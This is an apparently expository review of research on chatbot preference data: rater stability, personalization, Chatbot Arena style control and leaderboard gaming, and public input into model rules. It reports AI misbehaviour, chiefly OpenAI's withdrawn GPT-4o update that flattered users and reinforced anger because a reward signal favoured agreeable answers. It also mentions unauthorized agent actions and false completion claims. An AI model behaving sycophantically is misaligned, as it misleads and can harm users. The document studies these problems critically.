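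### Moral judgements repeated over two weeks

When researchers plan repeats, they know how many times they asked a question again, so they can calculate how often answers change. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. The patients differed in eight ways, including years on the waiting list, number of dependent children and past violent crimes. Each session contained 60 comparisons, including six that appeared twice in every session. The researchers analysed responses from 404 people who completed at least three sessions over up to two weeks.

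Participants departed from their own most common answer between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the comparison. With this number of repeats, someone choosing at random would depart from it about 34% to 38% of the time, so most answers were not guesses. Answers were more stable when seven of the eight differences favoured the same patient than when each patient had several advantages. Of the 1,410 people who began the study, those who kept returning were probably more committed, so these rates may understate instability in the wider population.

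Keswani and colleagues also fitted a model to each person's choices in each session. A person's models from two sessions tended to agree less when the sessions were further apart, although the correlation was weak (−0.12). Some participants came to rely on fewer differences between the patients. They may have worked out what mattered most to them, or become tired and looked for a shortcut. The researchers could not tell which from the choices alone. Later choices would be the better guide for developers if participants had learned something about their own values, but earlier ones would be better if participants were tired.

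Less stable participants were harder to predict. The study divided participants by how stable their answers and their fitted models were. Models trained on a participant's own choices had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for those less stable on both measures than for those more stable on both.

Choosing who receives a kidney is very different from choosing between two chatbot answers. The closest comparison for chatbot answers is the small retest in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, where raters also changed their minds more often when the decision was close.

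### When a later judgement is better informed

A changed rating can also mean that the rater has learned something. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026), Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues had eight people install a browser extension that prompted them to rate their chatbot conversations. If a person later opened an email that seemed related to a conversation, the extension prompted them to rate the conversation again. Over two weeks, the researchers collected both ratings for 71 conversations, with an average of 44 hours between the two.

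Ratings of trust changed in 40 conversations, falling in 32 and rising in 8. The average change was −0.38 on a five-point scale. One participant had told colleagues about a workplace policy that ChatGPT had described, then learned that the policy no longer existed. Another rated an answer as more relevant and accurate after reading several papers on the subject.

The fall in trust was barely statistically significant (p = 0.045), and trust was one of five qualities that the researchers tested. No comparison group rated the same answers again without new information. If some of the first ratings were high by chance, the second ones would tend to be lower anyway. The interviews are more persuasive than the averages because they show how acting on an answer can reveal faults that a rater could not have seen at first. A test–retest score would count the revised rating as inconsistent, even though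 it is the better one.

### Stated priorities and the features people reward

Raters may have stable preferences without knowing what causes them. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in 1977 that people have limited insight into the causes of their judgements, and often explain those judgements with a plausible theory. If so, a chatbot that adapts to the preferences its users describe could give them answers they like less.

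*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* tests this by comparing what PRISM participants said was important with how they scored answers. The analysis lets the weight of each text feature vary with the importance a participant gave to the matching quality, relative to the other qualities:

weight = β + γ × stated importance

For relevance to the prompt, the stand-in for helpfulness, the average weight β was about 3.7 points and γ was about 0.7, so a participant who prioritized helpfulness one standard deviation more than average would give relevance a weight of about 4.4. This was the clearest link among the seven qualities tested, but it was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for testing all seven. The average γ across the seven was 0.09, which is indistinguishable from zero.

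Most of the text features, such as the count of warnings used to measure safety, were poor measures of the qualities participants had in mind, so this result doesn't necessarily mean that participants didn't know what they valued. When the researchers instead measured each quality by how well other participants thought each model had done on it, the average γ rose to 0.93. People who prioritized factual answers, for example, tended to give higher scores to models that others considered factual.

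The match was specific to each quality, since the average γ fell to −0.06 when the researchers paired each priority with a different quality, such as factuality with creativity. However, the effect was less than one point, which is small when the best and worst answers in a conversation were typically 52 points apart. The models' reputations for different qualities were also closely correlated (0.92 on average), and averaging many people's opinions removes noise that the text features still contain. It is therefore unclear how much of the improvement comes from measuring what participants perceive and how much from using a more reliable measure.

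### Requests for shorter answers

Participants' specific requests predicted how much they rewarded length better than their general priorities did. Those who asked for shorter answers in their other conversations gave length less weight. If the relationship is a straight line, someone who asked for shorter answers in all their other conversations would have a length weight about 6 points lower than someone who made no requests about length, enough to cancel out the average weight of 5.56. Few people came close to that extreme, and the researchers' program detected even one such request from only 7% of participants.

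The link was weaker but still present when the analysis used only requests from earlier conversations. In contrast, participants' relative priorities among the seven qualities had no detectable relationship with the weight on length. Asking "Do you prefer short answers?" may therefore be more useful to developers than asking how much someone values helpfulness.

The program that searched for these requests missed about four in five of them, especially indirect ones such as asking for more examples. Requests also showed no clear link with the weight on length in the same conversation, though a link would be expected if people were complaining about the answers they had just scored.

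Participants also rated possible reasons for choosing an answer. Their rating of each reason closely matched their rating of the answer on the same quality, but was only weakly related to the answer's length, formatting and other features. Someone who said they chose an answer because it was informative was probably reporting a real impression, but we can't tell from that reason whether the answer seemed informative because of its facts or just its length. Participants also rated the reasons and qualities together at the end of the conversation, in similar wording, which may have made the ratings match more closely.

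### PRISM participants two years later

In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) invited PRISM participants back in September 2025, about 22 months after the original study. The 530 who took part came from 52 countries. Among them, the share using chatbots daily had risen from 5.3% to 32.3%.

Their stated wishes had changed much less. When they read the instructions they had written in 2023 for how an AI should behave, 92.0% agreed that the instructions still reflected their preferences. Nearly half (46.8%) edited the text, but most edits were small. The only theme that became significantly more common was a wish for personalized guidance, which rose from 42.2% to 49.8%.

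People can easily agree with their own words, especially when the instructions they wrote are as broad as asking for accurate and respectful answers. A stricter test would have asked participants to write new instructions before they saw the old ones. The result also concerns general wishes, so scores for individual answers could still be unstable.

Kirk and colleagues then tested whether a model trained on a participant's own ratings from 2023 would suit that person better than one trained on everyone's. Both started from the same small Llama model and learned directly from preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model. The individual version also learned a short set of numbers for each participant, which it processed before each prompt. The comparison models also included the original Llama model and a version given a written description of the participant.

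Participants spoke to all four models without knowing which was which. They chose the best opening answer, continued each conversation, then ranked the models and rated them from 0 to 100.

| Model | Chosen for the best opening answer | Final rating compared with the original model |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with individual preferences | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| Trained on pooled preferences | 28.5% | +4.3 |
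| Original model | 22.0% | 0 |
| Given a description of the participant | 17.7% | −3.6 |

Pooled training accounted for about three-quarters of the improvement in ratings. The individual model scored about 1.5 points higher than the pooled one, but participants did not rank either model first significantly more often than the other after the full conversation.

Length explains part of these results. Each additional 100 characters in an opening answer multiplied its odds of being chosen by 1.57, and the two trained models wrote longer answers than the others. When the researchers held length constant, the pooled model lost much more of its lead over the original than the individual model did. This suggests that the individual data reflected more than a preference for longer answers. The trained models were also more sycophantic, according to a model judge, and participants rated answers higher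 when they were more sycophantic, even with length held constant.

Individual training may have added so little because people mostly want the same things from a chatbot, or because six conversations from 2023 were too few to learn what made a person different. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the pooled model could already have learned which answers suited participants if they came back with the same subjects and style of writing. The poor result for written descriptions may not apply to stronger models, since the study used small open models and simple prompts.

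### How well can researchers predict one person's choices?

*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* randomly split each PRISM participant's conversations in half and estimated the weights of the text features separately in each half. If preferences were stable, participants with high weights in one half should also have had high weights in the other. The average correlation was only 0.02, which at first looks like strong evidence against stable individual preferences.

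A simulation shows that that conclusion would be wrong, because with about six conversations per person, the estimates are so noisy that real preferences can look random. When the researchers analysed all the participants together, they found stable differences between people for five of the twelve features, with the largest for length. They then simulated participants with differences of the same size and the same number of conversations as the real ones. The correlation for length was still only 0.04. When they doubled the differences, the correlation was no higher than 0.13 for any feature.

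For the same reason, information about individuals barely improved predictions. A model pooling everyone's ratings put 65.8% of pairs of answers in the right order. Adding a participant's stated priorities produced no detectable gain, and adding demographic information reduced accuracy by 0.55 percentage points. Adding requests from the participant's other conversations helped most, but raised accuracy by only 0.13 points. Switching to a better pooled model without personal information raised it by 1.11 points.

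Simulated users did not solve the problem either. Kirk and colleagues gave GPT-4o each returning participant's profile and the full text of their conversations, and asked it to rank the four models as that person would. Its group-level rankings closely matched the human ones, but it identified an individual's favourite only 40.1% of the time, against 25% by chance. When GPT-4o held the conversations itself, its accuracy fell to 32.3%.

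Expecting 100% would be unfair because participants' own judgements were not fully consistent. They rated and ranked the models at the end of the same conversations, but the model they rated highest was also the one they ranked first in only 68.8% of trials. A system that reproduced a participant's ratings perfectly would therefore have missed their top-ranked model in almost a third of trials.

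## Correcting rankings and training data for unwanted factors

Leaderboard operators can adjust scores to reduce the influence of an unwanted factor, such as length, without collecting new ratings. Developers can do the same by changing their training data or how a model learns from it.

### Style control on Chatbot Arena

In August 2024, LMSYS, the research group that then ran Chatbot Arena, wanted to know why OpenAI's small GPT-4o mini ranked so high, and why Anthropic's Claude models ranked lower than users' experience suggested. Its *Does style matter?* introduced style control, which extends the Bradley–Terry regression to include an answer's length in tokens (words or parts of words) and its numbers of headings, lists and bold passages. Each model's adjusted score then estimates how well it would do if both answers had the same length and formatting.

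LMSYS measures each difference as a proportion of the two answers' total:

difference = (a − b) / (a + b)

Here a and b are the lengths of the two answers, or the number of lists, headings or bold passages in each. The result is 0.33 for answers of 40 and 20 tokens, but only 0.02 for answers of 520 and 500 tokens. LMSYS then rescales the four properties to make their coefficients comparable.

Length had the largest coefficient, at 0.249, so a one-unit advantage in length gave an answer about a 56% chance of beating an otherwise equal one. The coefficients for lists, headings and bold text were between 0.019 and 0.031. When LMSYS left length out of the regression, the coefficient for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111, probably because longer answers tend to contain more lists.

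The table gives some of the overall ranks before and after the adjustment. Models could share a rank.

| Model | No adjustment | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest version) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

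The two small models, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini, had shared sixth place with Claude 3.5 Sonnet but fell well behind it. LMSYS also wrote that Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially, but that model ranked sixth overall before and after the full adjustment. On difficult prompts, it rose only from fourth to third.

### Whether the adjustment removes real quality

A list can make instructions easier to follow, and a longer answer may explain more. If voters choose these answers because they are more useful, a score adjusted for style leaves out part of what makes a model good. LMSYS acknowledges this problem and gives the example of a reasoning question, where working through the steps can make an answer longer and better.

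Suppose two models both write answers one unit longer than their opponents'. The first uses the extra length to show the steps of a solution, and the second uses it to repeat the question. Style control lowers both scores by about 0.249, or 43 points on Arena's Elo-like scale. If the worked steps win more votes than extra length usually does, the first model keeps only the gain above those 43 points. If voters ignored the second model's padding, its score still drops by 43 points, even though the padding hadn't raised it.

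The correction can also be too small. Movva and colleagues found a much larger advantage for formatting on Arena than LMSYS's coefficients suggest. The two studies used different votes and measures, which may partly explain the gap. But LMSYS also estimated the models' strengths in the same regression as the effects of formatting, so a model that nearly always uses headings and lists may keep some of their benefit in its adjusted score.

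LMSYS said it hoped to run randomized trials of length and formatting. These could show whether adding a list wins votes, but not whether the list helps the reader. To find that out, researchers could give some people instructions as a list and others the same instructions as prose, then measure how quickly and accurately each group follows them. If the list helps, a ranking of models by usefulness should count it in the model's favour.

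### How Arena adjusts its rankings now

The site became LMArena and then, in early 2026, Arena. It publishes its text, vision, search and document rankings both with and without style control. It has also released its ranking code, which it says handles the style-controlled leaderboards, so outsiders can try other adjustments.

The same adjustment does not suit every task. Arena made the ordinary Bradley–Terry ranking the default for search in August 2025, after noticing that style affected votes differently there, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a rival leaderboard that adjusts for loading time as well as length and formatting.

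In March 2026, Arena began turning 10% of its ordinary one-model chats into comparisons between two randomly chosen models. The votes revealed two new biases. Voters favoured the answer on the left, and models had an advantage when a model from the same company had written the earlier part of the conversation. Since May 2026, the regression has included a term for each bias.

These corrections are easier to defend than the one for formatting. Being shown on the left can't make an answer more useful. Matching earlier answers in a conversation might please a user, but the advantage depends on which company's model that user happened to start with.

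Arena deals with some other problems by discarding votes. It excludes votes from conversations in which users try to find out which model they are talking to, because those users could then vote for a brand. Such votes made up less than 4% of the total when Arena strengthened the filter in July 2025. Two months later, it also began removing votes by users with statistically abnormal voting patterns.

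### Reversing votes against refusals

Adjusting a leaderboard doesn't change the votes, so a reward model trained on those votes can still learn the unwanted preference. Movva and colleagues instead changed the data, swapping the chosen and rejected answers in up to 1,000 of the Arena pairs where their refusal feature was strongest, so that the refusal usually counted as the better answer. They then trained a small reward model, based on the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, on the altered data.

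The "+37%" safety gain in the abstract is the rise, in percentage points, in the reward model's accuracy on the safety questions in RewardBench 2, a newer version of the RewardBench test. Accuracy rose from 8.9% with the original votes to 46.2% after 1,000 reversals. Choosing at random would give 25%, so training on the original votes made the reward model choose wrong answers far more often than chance. The corrected model did better than chance but still got more than half of the questions wrong.

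Movva and colleagues found that accuracy on the rest of the test, which includes mathematics and instruction following, stayed within the original model's margin of error, so a small loss is still possible. They tested only the reward model, and a chatbot trained with it might behave differently. A single safety score also doesn't show how the model treats harmless requests that sound dangerous. Developers would need to check those separately, because a correction that rewards refusals could lead the model to favor refusing them too.

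The researchers also recalculated Arena's ranking with reversed votes. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro, while Llama 4 Maverick fell five places. Sixteen of the 30 models gained or lost at least 50 points.

Reversing a vote has a larger effect than deleting it. Suppose a model wins 50 of 100 comparisons, and 10 of its losses are correct refusals. Deleting those losses raises its win rate to about 56% (50 of 90), while reversing them raises it to 60%. Reversal also replaces the voters' judgement with the researchers' own, whereas deletion only treats the votes as uninformative. Reversal makes sense for training a model to follow a chosen safety standard, but the resulting ranking no longer records what voters preferred.

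### Keeping the original mix of preferences

Another option is to change how a model learns from the comparisons. A more accurate reward model isn't necessarily less biased. Oprea and Bâra added separate inputs for length and other features, which improved predictions. But if raters favour padding, a model can predict their choices better by scoring padded responses higher. Developers couldn't solve this just by switching off the length input, because the reward model also processes the text and can still detect its length.

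Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation*, address biases that grow when a model trains repeatedly on its own answers. Their method uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on chosen and rejected answers without a separate reward model. The language model's own probabilities serve as the reward:

reward = β × log(p_now / p_start)

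Here p_now is the trained model's probability of giving an answer, p_start is the starting model's probability of giving it, and β sets the scale of the reward. Suppose β is 0.1 and training makes answer A 20 times more probable while leaving B unchanged. A's reward is then about 0.3 higher than B's, which corresponds to a 57% chance that A is preferred.

In the next round of training, A simply counts as the chosen answer, because its chance is above 50%. A slight preference for lists can therefore decide the chosen answer in every pair where it moves one answer above 50%, and training on those choices strengthens the preference. Kim and colleagues found that over several rounds, the mix of preferences in models trained this way moved further and further from the original.

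To prevent this, the method assigns each new prompt a set of preferences, so that the overall mix stays the same:

1. GPT-4o reads existing comparisons and infers why the chosen answer won. It picks one of five options in each of five areas: style, tone, harmlessness, background knowledge and informativeness. The options for style are clarity, conciseness, format, vividness and consistency.
2. Five small classifiers learn to predict these options from the user's prompt alone.
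3. For each new batch of prompts, a program adjusts the predictions until each option is as common as it was in the original comparisons. It changes the individual predictions as little as possible.
4. A language model turns the options selected for a prompt into two differently worded sets of instructions. The model in training writes one answer under each, because answers written under the same instructions were too similar to compare usefully.
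5. The model's own reward picks the better answer, and the model trains on the result. The process then repeats with new prompts, and the two sets of instructions become more alike so that the comparisons get harder.

Suppose conciseness explained 20% of the original choices, but the classifier gives it an average probability of only 10% across a new batch. The third step raises that average to 20%, mainly by increasing the probability of "conciseness" for prompts where it was already plausible. Some answers in every round will then be written to be brief, even if the model has begun to tend towards longer ones.

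Kim and colleagues tested the method on a version of Mistral 7B, a small open model, with 10,000 initial comparisons and four batches of 5,000 new prompts. They measured the model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, an automatic test that adjusts for length. The method raised the win rate by 7.66 percentage points over the starting model, 2.11 points more than a standard approach that used a separate reward model to choose the better answers. It also reduced the growth in length bias, although they had not designed it to do so.

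The evidence that the method preserves human preferences is weaker. The initial comparisons came from UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 made the judgements, although Kim and colleagues describe it as human preference data. GPT-4o also supplied the reasons for the choices and measured how the mix changed during training. The results therefore show that the method can slow drift away from the starting data, but not that human raters would prefer the answers.

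Because the method keeps the same mix as the original comparisons, it also preserves any unwanted preferences in them, such as a preference for complying with dangerous requests. Developers would have to correct the comparisons first, for example by relabelling them.

### The Llama 4 version on LMArena

A public ranking gives developers a commercial reason to train models to win votes. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) wrote in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* that billions of dollars of investment were being evaluated based on the Arena's scores. Some ways of winning votes, such as correcting a chatbot's mistakes, also make it more useful, but others work only because voters can't check an answer or have tastes that most users don't share.

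In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4, which included the model Maverick. According to *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, a 2025 report by 404 Media, Maverick had reached second place on LMArena with a version "optimized for conversationality", which differed from the version developers could download.

In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that the version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". It also said that Meta had not interpreted LMArena's policy as expected. LMArena released more than 2,000 of the comparisons, added the downloadable model to the site and promised to update its policies.

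The votes may have been sincere, but the score was for a customized version that Meta had not released, and people choosing a model could take it as a measure of the one they would get. If Meta had released the customized version, the score would have described the right model, but people would still have needed other tests to find out whether it was accurate or good at programming.

### Private testing and selected scores

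Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh and colleagues) criticized LMArena for letting a few companies test several models privately and publish only the score of the version they preferred. Meta, Google and Amazon benefited most in the period studied. The paper reports that one provider tested 27 private variants.

When a company picks the variant with the highest score, that score tends to be too high, even if all the variants are equally good. If it tests ten identical variants, each with 3,000 votes against equally strong opponents, each score will typically be off by about 6 points on Arena's scale by chance. The highest of the ten will be about 10 points too high on average, because picking the highest score favors upward errors.

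In a simulation, *The Leaderboard Illusion* found a much larger gain of about 100 points from testing ten variants. With thousands of votes per variant, chance alone wouldn't produce a gain that large, so most of it would have to come from real differences in how much voters liked the variants. The researchers also submitted several variants to the real site and found that picking the highest scorer could raise the score even when the models were identical or nearly so.

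In their first reply, which Willison quotes, the operators defended themselves by saying that they published only the score of the model a company released to the public. That rule prevents a company from advertising the score of a variant that nobody can use. But it doesn't remove the part of a selected score that is due to luck, and it still lets a company with many private tests learn more about voters' tastes than one with few.

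Collecting new votes after a model's release can remove an advantage that came from luck. Since September 2025, Arena has marked a model's score as "preliminary" if the model was tested anonymously before its release, until enough new votes arrive. New votes would not remove an advantage that came from tuning the model to please voters, because later voters would probably like the same things.

In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena rejected one criticism as "not supported by evidence" and said that its site shows the best models more often, whichever company made them, to give visitors a better experience. The largest companies often have several of the best models, so even if the rule is neutral, it gives them more votes and therefore more information about what visitors like.

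LMArena depended on people trusting its ranking, and several of its critics worked at Cohere, whose models, the 404 Media report notes, did not appear to rank very highly. Whatever either side's interests, anyone can use arithmetic to check the effect of choosing the best of several scores. It is harder for outsiders to establish how much this changed particular companies' ranks, because only the operators have complete records of the private tests.

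### Chasing new ways to win votes

Style control reduces the benefit of adding headings or length, but developers can still gain from properties the regression leaves out. In April 2025, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* observed that recent models seemed more emotionally expressive than earlier ones. The site responded with "sentiment control", which adds the number of emojis and a five-step measure of how positive an answer is to the regression. The operators acknowledged that positive language might go with better answers, so the objection to style control applies here too. They also have to notice each new tactic before they can adjust for it.

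Arena has since added rankings that rely less on votes. Its Agent Arena, launched in June 2026, records what happens when models carry out tasks, including whether users download the resulting files or have to ask again. In October, it added an Alignment Index, which tracks failures such as unauthorized actions and false claims that a task is complete.

Measures of behaviour can also reward the wrong thing. Until September 2026, Agent Arena's steerability score counted only whether a model fixed a mistake right after a user corrected it. Models that made more mistakes had more chances to pass, while those that were right the first time earned no credit. A developer training a model to raise that score would have had no reason to prevent mistakes. Arena now assesses every turn it can judge.

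## Deciding which preferences should become alignment goals

When Movva and colleagues reversed Arena votes against refusals, they replaced the voters' judgement with their own safety standard. Developers face a similar decision about every factor they find. If a study shows that raters choose longer or more flattering answers, developers still have to decide whether a chatbot should write them.

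### Why a preference doesn't settle the goal

A preference study could support the claim that Arena voters prefer answers that comply with toxic requests. Concluding that a chatbot should therefore comply also requires assuming that it should do whatever voters prefer. The study can't support that assumption, which is about what developers ought to do, so someone can accept the study's results and still reject the assumption.

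One reason to reject a preference as an alignment goal is that raters may have missed something. Search Arena voters rewarded irrelevant citations about as much as relevant ones, though few would say they wanted irrelevant ones. In other cases, the answer affects people who had no vote. For example, a user may be pleased with a convincing scam email that would harm the person who receives it. The raters may also differ from the people who will use the model, as HUMAINE's age differences suggest, or they may have no stable view.

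Even a study without any of these faults would not settle which preferences should become alignment goals. If every student wanted a chatbot to write their essays, and understood how little they would learn, teachers and developers could still disagree about whether it should do so.

### Four ways to respond to a factor

Developers can train towards a factor, ignore it, train against it, or leave it to the user. Ignoring a factor takes work, because a reward model will otherwise learn it from the raters' choices. To ignore length, for example, developers can adjust the training data so that longer answers win no more often than equally good shorter ones.

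Clarity is a good candidate for an alignment goal. Readers can usually tell immediately whether they understand an answer, and a clearer answer to a harmless question hurts nobody. Developers still have to measure accuracy separately, because a clear explanation can be wrong.

An answer length that suits everyone is harder to choose. Most PRISM participants scored longer answers higher, but some scored them lower, and the same person may want a much longer answer about a mortgage than about the weather. Developers can reward useful detail regardless of word count and let users ask for longer or shorter answers.

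Flattery should count against an answer when it replaces an honest assessment. Someone who asks whether a business plan is sound may enjoy hearing that it is brilliant, but they need to know whether it will lose money. They might also want encouragement, which a chatbot can offer without calling a bad plan good. Developers can therefore train against false praise and let users choose how warm the tone should be.

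Whether a model should refuse depends on the request. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives examples from the Model Spec, the company's public document on how its models should behave. A model should refuse to help build a bomb, whatever the user says. It should write a business plan for a tobacco company without making the user justify the business. It normally avoids abuse, but it can "roast" a user who asks for that. A reward model that gave refusals the same weight for every prompt would get at least one of these cases wrong.

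### The withdrawal of GPT-4o's April 2025 update

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. By Sunday, the company had concluded that the model wasn't behaving as intended. It changed the model's hidden instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users excessively, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. OpenAI saw a risk that this would harm people's mental health and lead them to rely on the model emotionally.

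OpenAI trains its models on several weighted reward signals. One update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. A thumbs-down often points to a real fault, but users' ratings can also favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose an honest answer scores 0 on both signals, while a flattering one scores −0.5 on the primary signal and +1 on users' ratings. If the ratings have a weight of 10%, the flattering answer's total is:

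0.9 × (−0.5) + 0.1 × 1 = −0.35

Training then favours the honest answer. If the weight of the ratings rises to 40%, the total becomes:

0.6 × (−0.5) + 0.4 × 1 = +0.10

Training now rewards flattery, even though the primary signal penalises it as much as before. OpenAI did not disclose the real signal weights, so outsiders can't tell how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data mattered.

The company blamed that data only in part. The update also included fresher data and changes to memory, and each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI's earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem simply to too much focus on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's interactions with ChatGPT develop over time.

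Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests had generally looked good. In an A/B test, which gives a small share of users the new version and compares the results, people seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and didn't explicitly report sycophancy. OpenAI's launch process had no test for sycophancy. The company released the update because users had responded well, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

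The A/B test was a poor check on the new reward signal because thumbs ratings were one of the measures OpenAI used in such tests. A model that has learned to earn a thumbs-up will tend to do well on that measure. The expert testers were judging by a different standard, so their doubts, though vague, deserved more weight than they seemed to when set against the test results.

OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process. It also committed to blocking a launch over behavioural problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even if the only evidence was testers' judgement and the A/B results were good. It also planned to let users opt into an early testing phase and choose from several personalities.

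OpenAI also planned to give long-term user satisfaction much more weight. This could detect advice that people later regret, but it might not detect dependence, because someone who has come to rely on a flattering chatbot could still be satisfied with it months later.

### Rules that raters enforce and rules that the public writes

Developers can also write down what they want and ask raters to judge answers by it. In 2022, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues at DeepMind wrote 23 rules for a chatbot called Sparrow, including not making threats and not pretending to be human. Raters chose between answers in some conversations. In others, they tried to make the model break a particular rule and then reported whether it had. The researchers trained one reward model on the choices and another on the reports.

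After Sparrow was trained, raters who tried to make it break a rule succeeded 8% of the time, about a third as often as with the original model. Because each judgement concerned a single rule, the researchers could see which rules the model broke most. The raters enforced the rules but had no part in choosing them.

In the 2023 project *Collective Constitutional AI*, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, asked roughly 1,000 Americans to help write the principles for a model. Participants voted on statements about how a chatbot should behave and could add their own. They produced 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. A program sorted the participants into two groups by how they voted, and the researchers favoured statements that both groups supported.

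Researchers have measured a statement's support across groups by multiplying the groups' rates of agreement. Suppose one group contains 80% of the participants and the other 20%. If 90% of the large group and 20% of the small one agree with a statement, its overall support is 76%, but the product is only 0.18. A statement with 60% support in each group has a product of 0.36, so it ranks higher despite having less overall support.

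The public's principles overlapped with Anthropic's by about half and emphasized objectivity and accessibility more. A model trained on them did about as well on tests of knowledge and mathematics as one trained on Anthropic's principles, and showed less social bias. The project showed that members of the public can supply usable rules, though Anthropic's staff still moderated, merged and reworded the statements. Statements that divided the two groups were mostly left out.

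### Public input into OpenAI's Model Spec

By February 2025, OpenAI was running pilot studies with around 1,000 people. In August, it published *Collective alignment* (2025), which compared the public's views with the Model Spec. The roughly 1,000 participants lived in 19 countries, with about a third in the US, and all had to be able to read English.

Participants reviewed 5 to 20 prompts for which people might reasonably want different answers. For each prompt, they ranked four answers, explained their ranking, and rated criteria for a good answer. GPT-4o wrote one of the answers, and the other three reflected different opinions about how to respond. GPT-5 Thinking then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, which participants didn't read.

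Participants agreed with GPT-5 Thinking's rankings about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty about uncertainty, fairness and objectivity. The disagreements were mainly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80% figure probably overstates how well the written rules match people's views. OpenAI acknowledges that GPT-5 Thinking had already learned from data on human preferences, which probably influenced how it interpreted the rules. Where the rules were vague, the model may have ranked answers by what people usually like. A different model might also have applied the same rules differently.

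OpenAI tried two ways of turning disagreements into changes. In one, a reasoning model looked for patterns, proposed new wording, and tested whether it brought the model's rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and proposed changes, and a model checked whether participants' written explanations supported them. The researcher picked up subtler points, such as how people would want a chatbot to treat an indirect sign of suicidal intent, but couldn't have read the responses of a much larger group.

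One adopted change concerned political persuasion. The old text allowed "general" persuasive content. According to OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), which reproduces the new text, it now allows content for a broad or unspecified audience, regardless of which politician, party or campaign the content is about. It still prohibits exploiting the characteristics of a particular person or group to manipulate them.

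OpenAI did not adopt two other proposals. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports that many participants wanted models to write more tailored political content, which OpenAI declined because of the risk of targeting individuals on a large scale. Many also supported erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI agreed in principle but postponed it until it had done more research and product work.

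OpenAI says it was cautious because participants judged each answer in isolation. A political message tailored to one voter can look harmless, while millions of them could change an election. This is a fair reason not to treat the rankings as votes on policy. But it also means that participants had no chance to weigh the wider risks themselves. OpenAI weighed those risks in an internal review and did not ask participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant.

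*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) examined the criteria that participants in the same survey had rated and written. Removing unusable material left about 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts. Many of the criteria conflicted. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, some participants wanted no moral or religious commentary, while others wanted the answer to cover gender equality or the Islamic context.

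The researchers also made a shorter version with up to four compatible, highly rated criteria for each prompt, and tested both versions on new answers to 140 prompts. The averaged criteria predicted the crowd's preferences better than those of individual raters. The answer that met the criteria better won a little over 60% of individual raters' choices, but matched the crowd's combined ranking about 75% of the time. Hitzig and colleagues warn that the short version often reflects the dominant views among participants, and that a model trained to raise its score might meet the criteria only superficially or write too much.

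### User approval in developers' 2026 documents

In March 2026, OpenAI described a commitment in the Model Spec to optimize answers for users' benefit, not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". Approval is therefore not the goal in itself. But "non-beneficial" is open to interpretation, because OpenAI has to decide when spending time with a chatbot is good for people.

Users have more control over some behaviours than others. A model can adapt its tone and style to hints in the conversation, but should depart from truthfulness or objectivity only if the user explicitly asks. Someone who writes excitedly might get an excited reply, but the model should still tell them the same facts. Certain safety rules apply whatever the user or a business customer asks for.

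In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic tells Claude to give weight to users' long-term well-being as well as their immediate interests, and not to flatter people or encourage excessive engagement. Anthropic accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may be happy never to learn how to write it, but finished code might not help someone who has said they want to improve their programming.

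A written commitment is only useful if models follow it. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) tested OpenAI's models on 596 short conversations covering 225 specific points in the Model Spec. GPT-4o complied in 72% of the conversations, GPT-5 Thinking in 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87%.

GPT-5 Thinking also graded the answers, so its top score may partly reflect a tendency to favour its own answers. Guo and Wolfe checked the marking criteria against answers that people had labelled as compliant or not, which reduces this concern but doesn't remove it. The conversations were mostly simple and everyday, and the overall score treats a minor lapse in style the same as a serious failure. Still, the test measures something different from user approval, since a flattering answer that users loved would fail if it broke the rule against sycophancy.

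### A disagreement between raters

The question about polygyny can show how different views of alignment lead to different answers. Suppose answer A lists the economic advantages of polygyny, such as more people to work the land, and answer B lists the same advantages but adds a paragraph on how it affects women. Of 100 raters, 70 prefer A and 30 prefer B.
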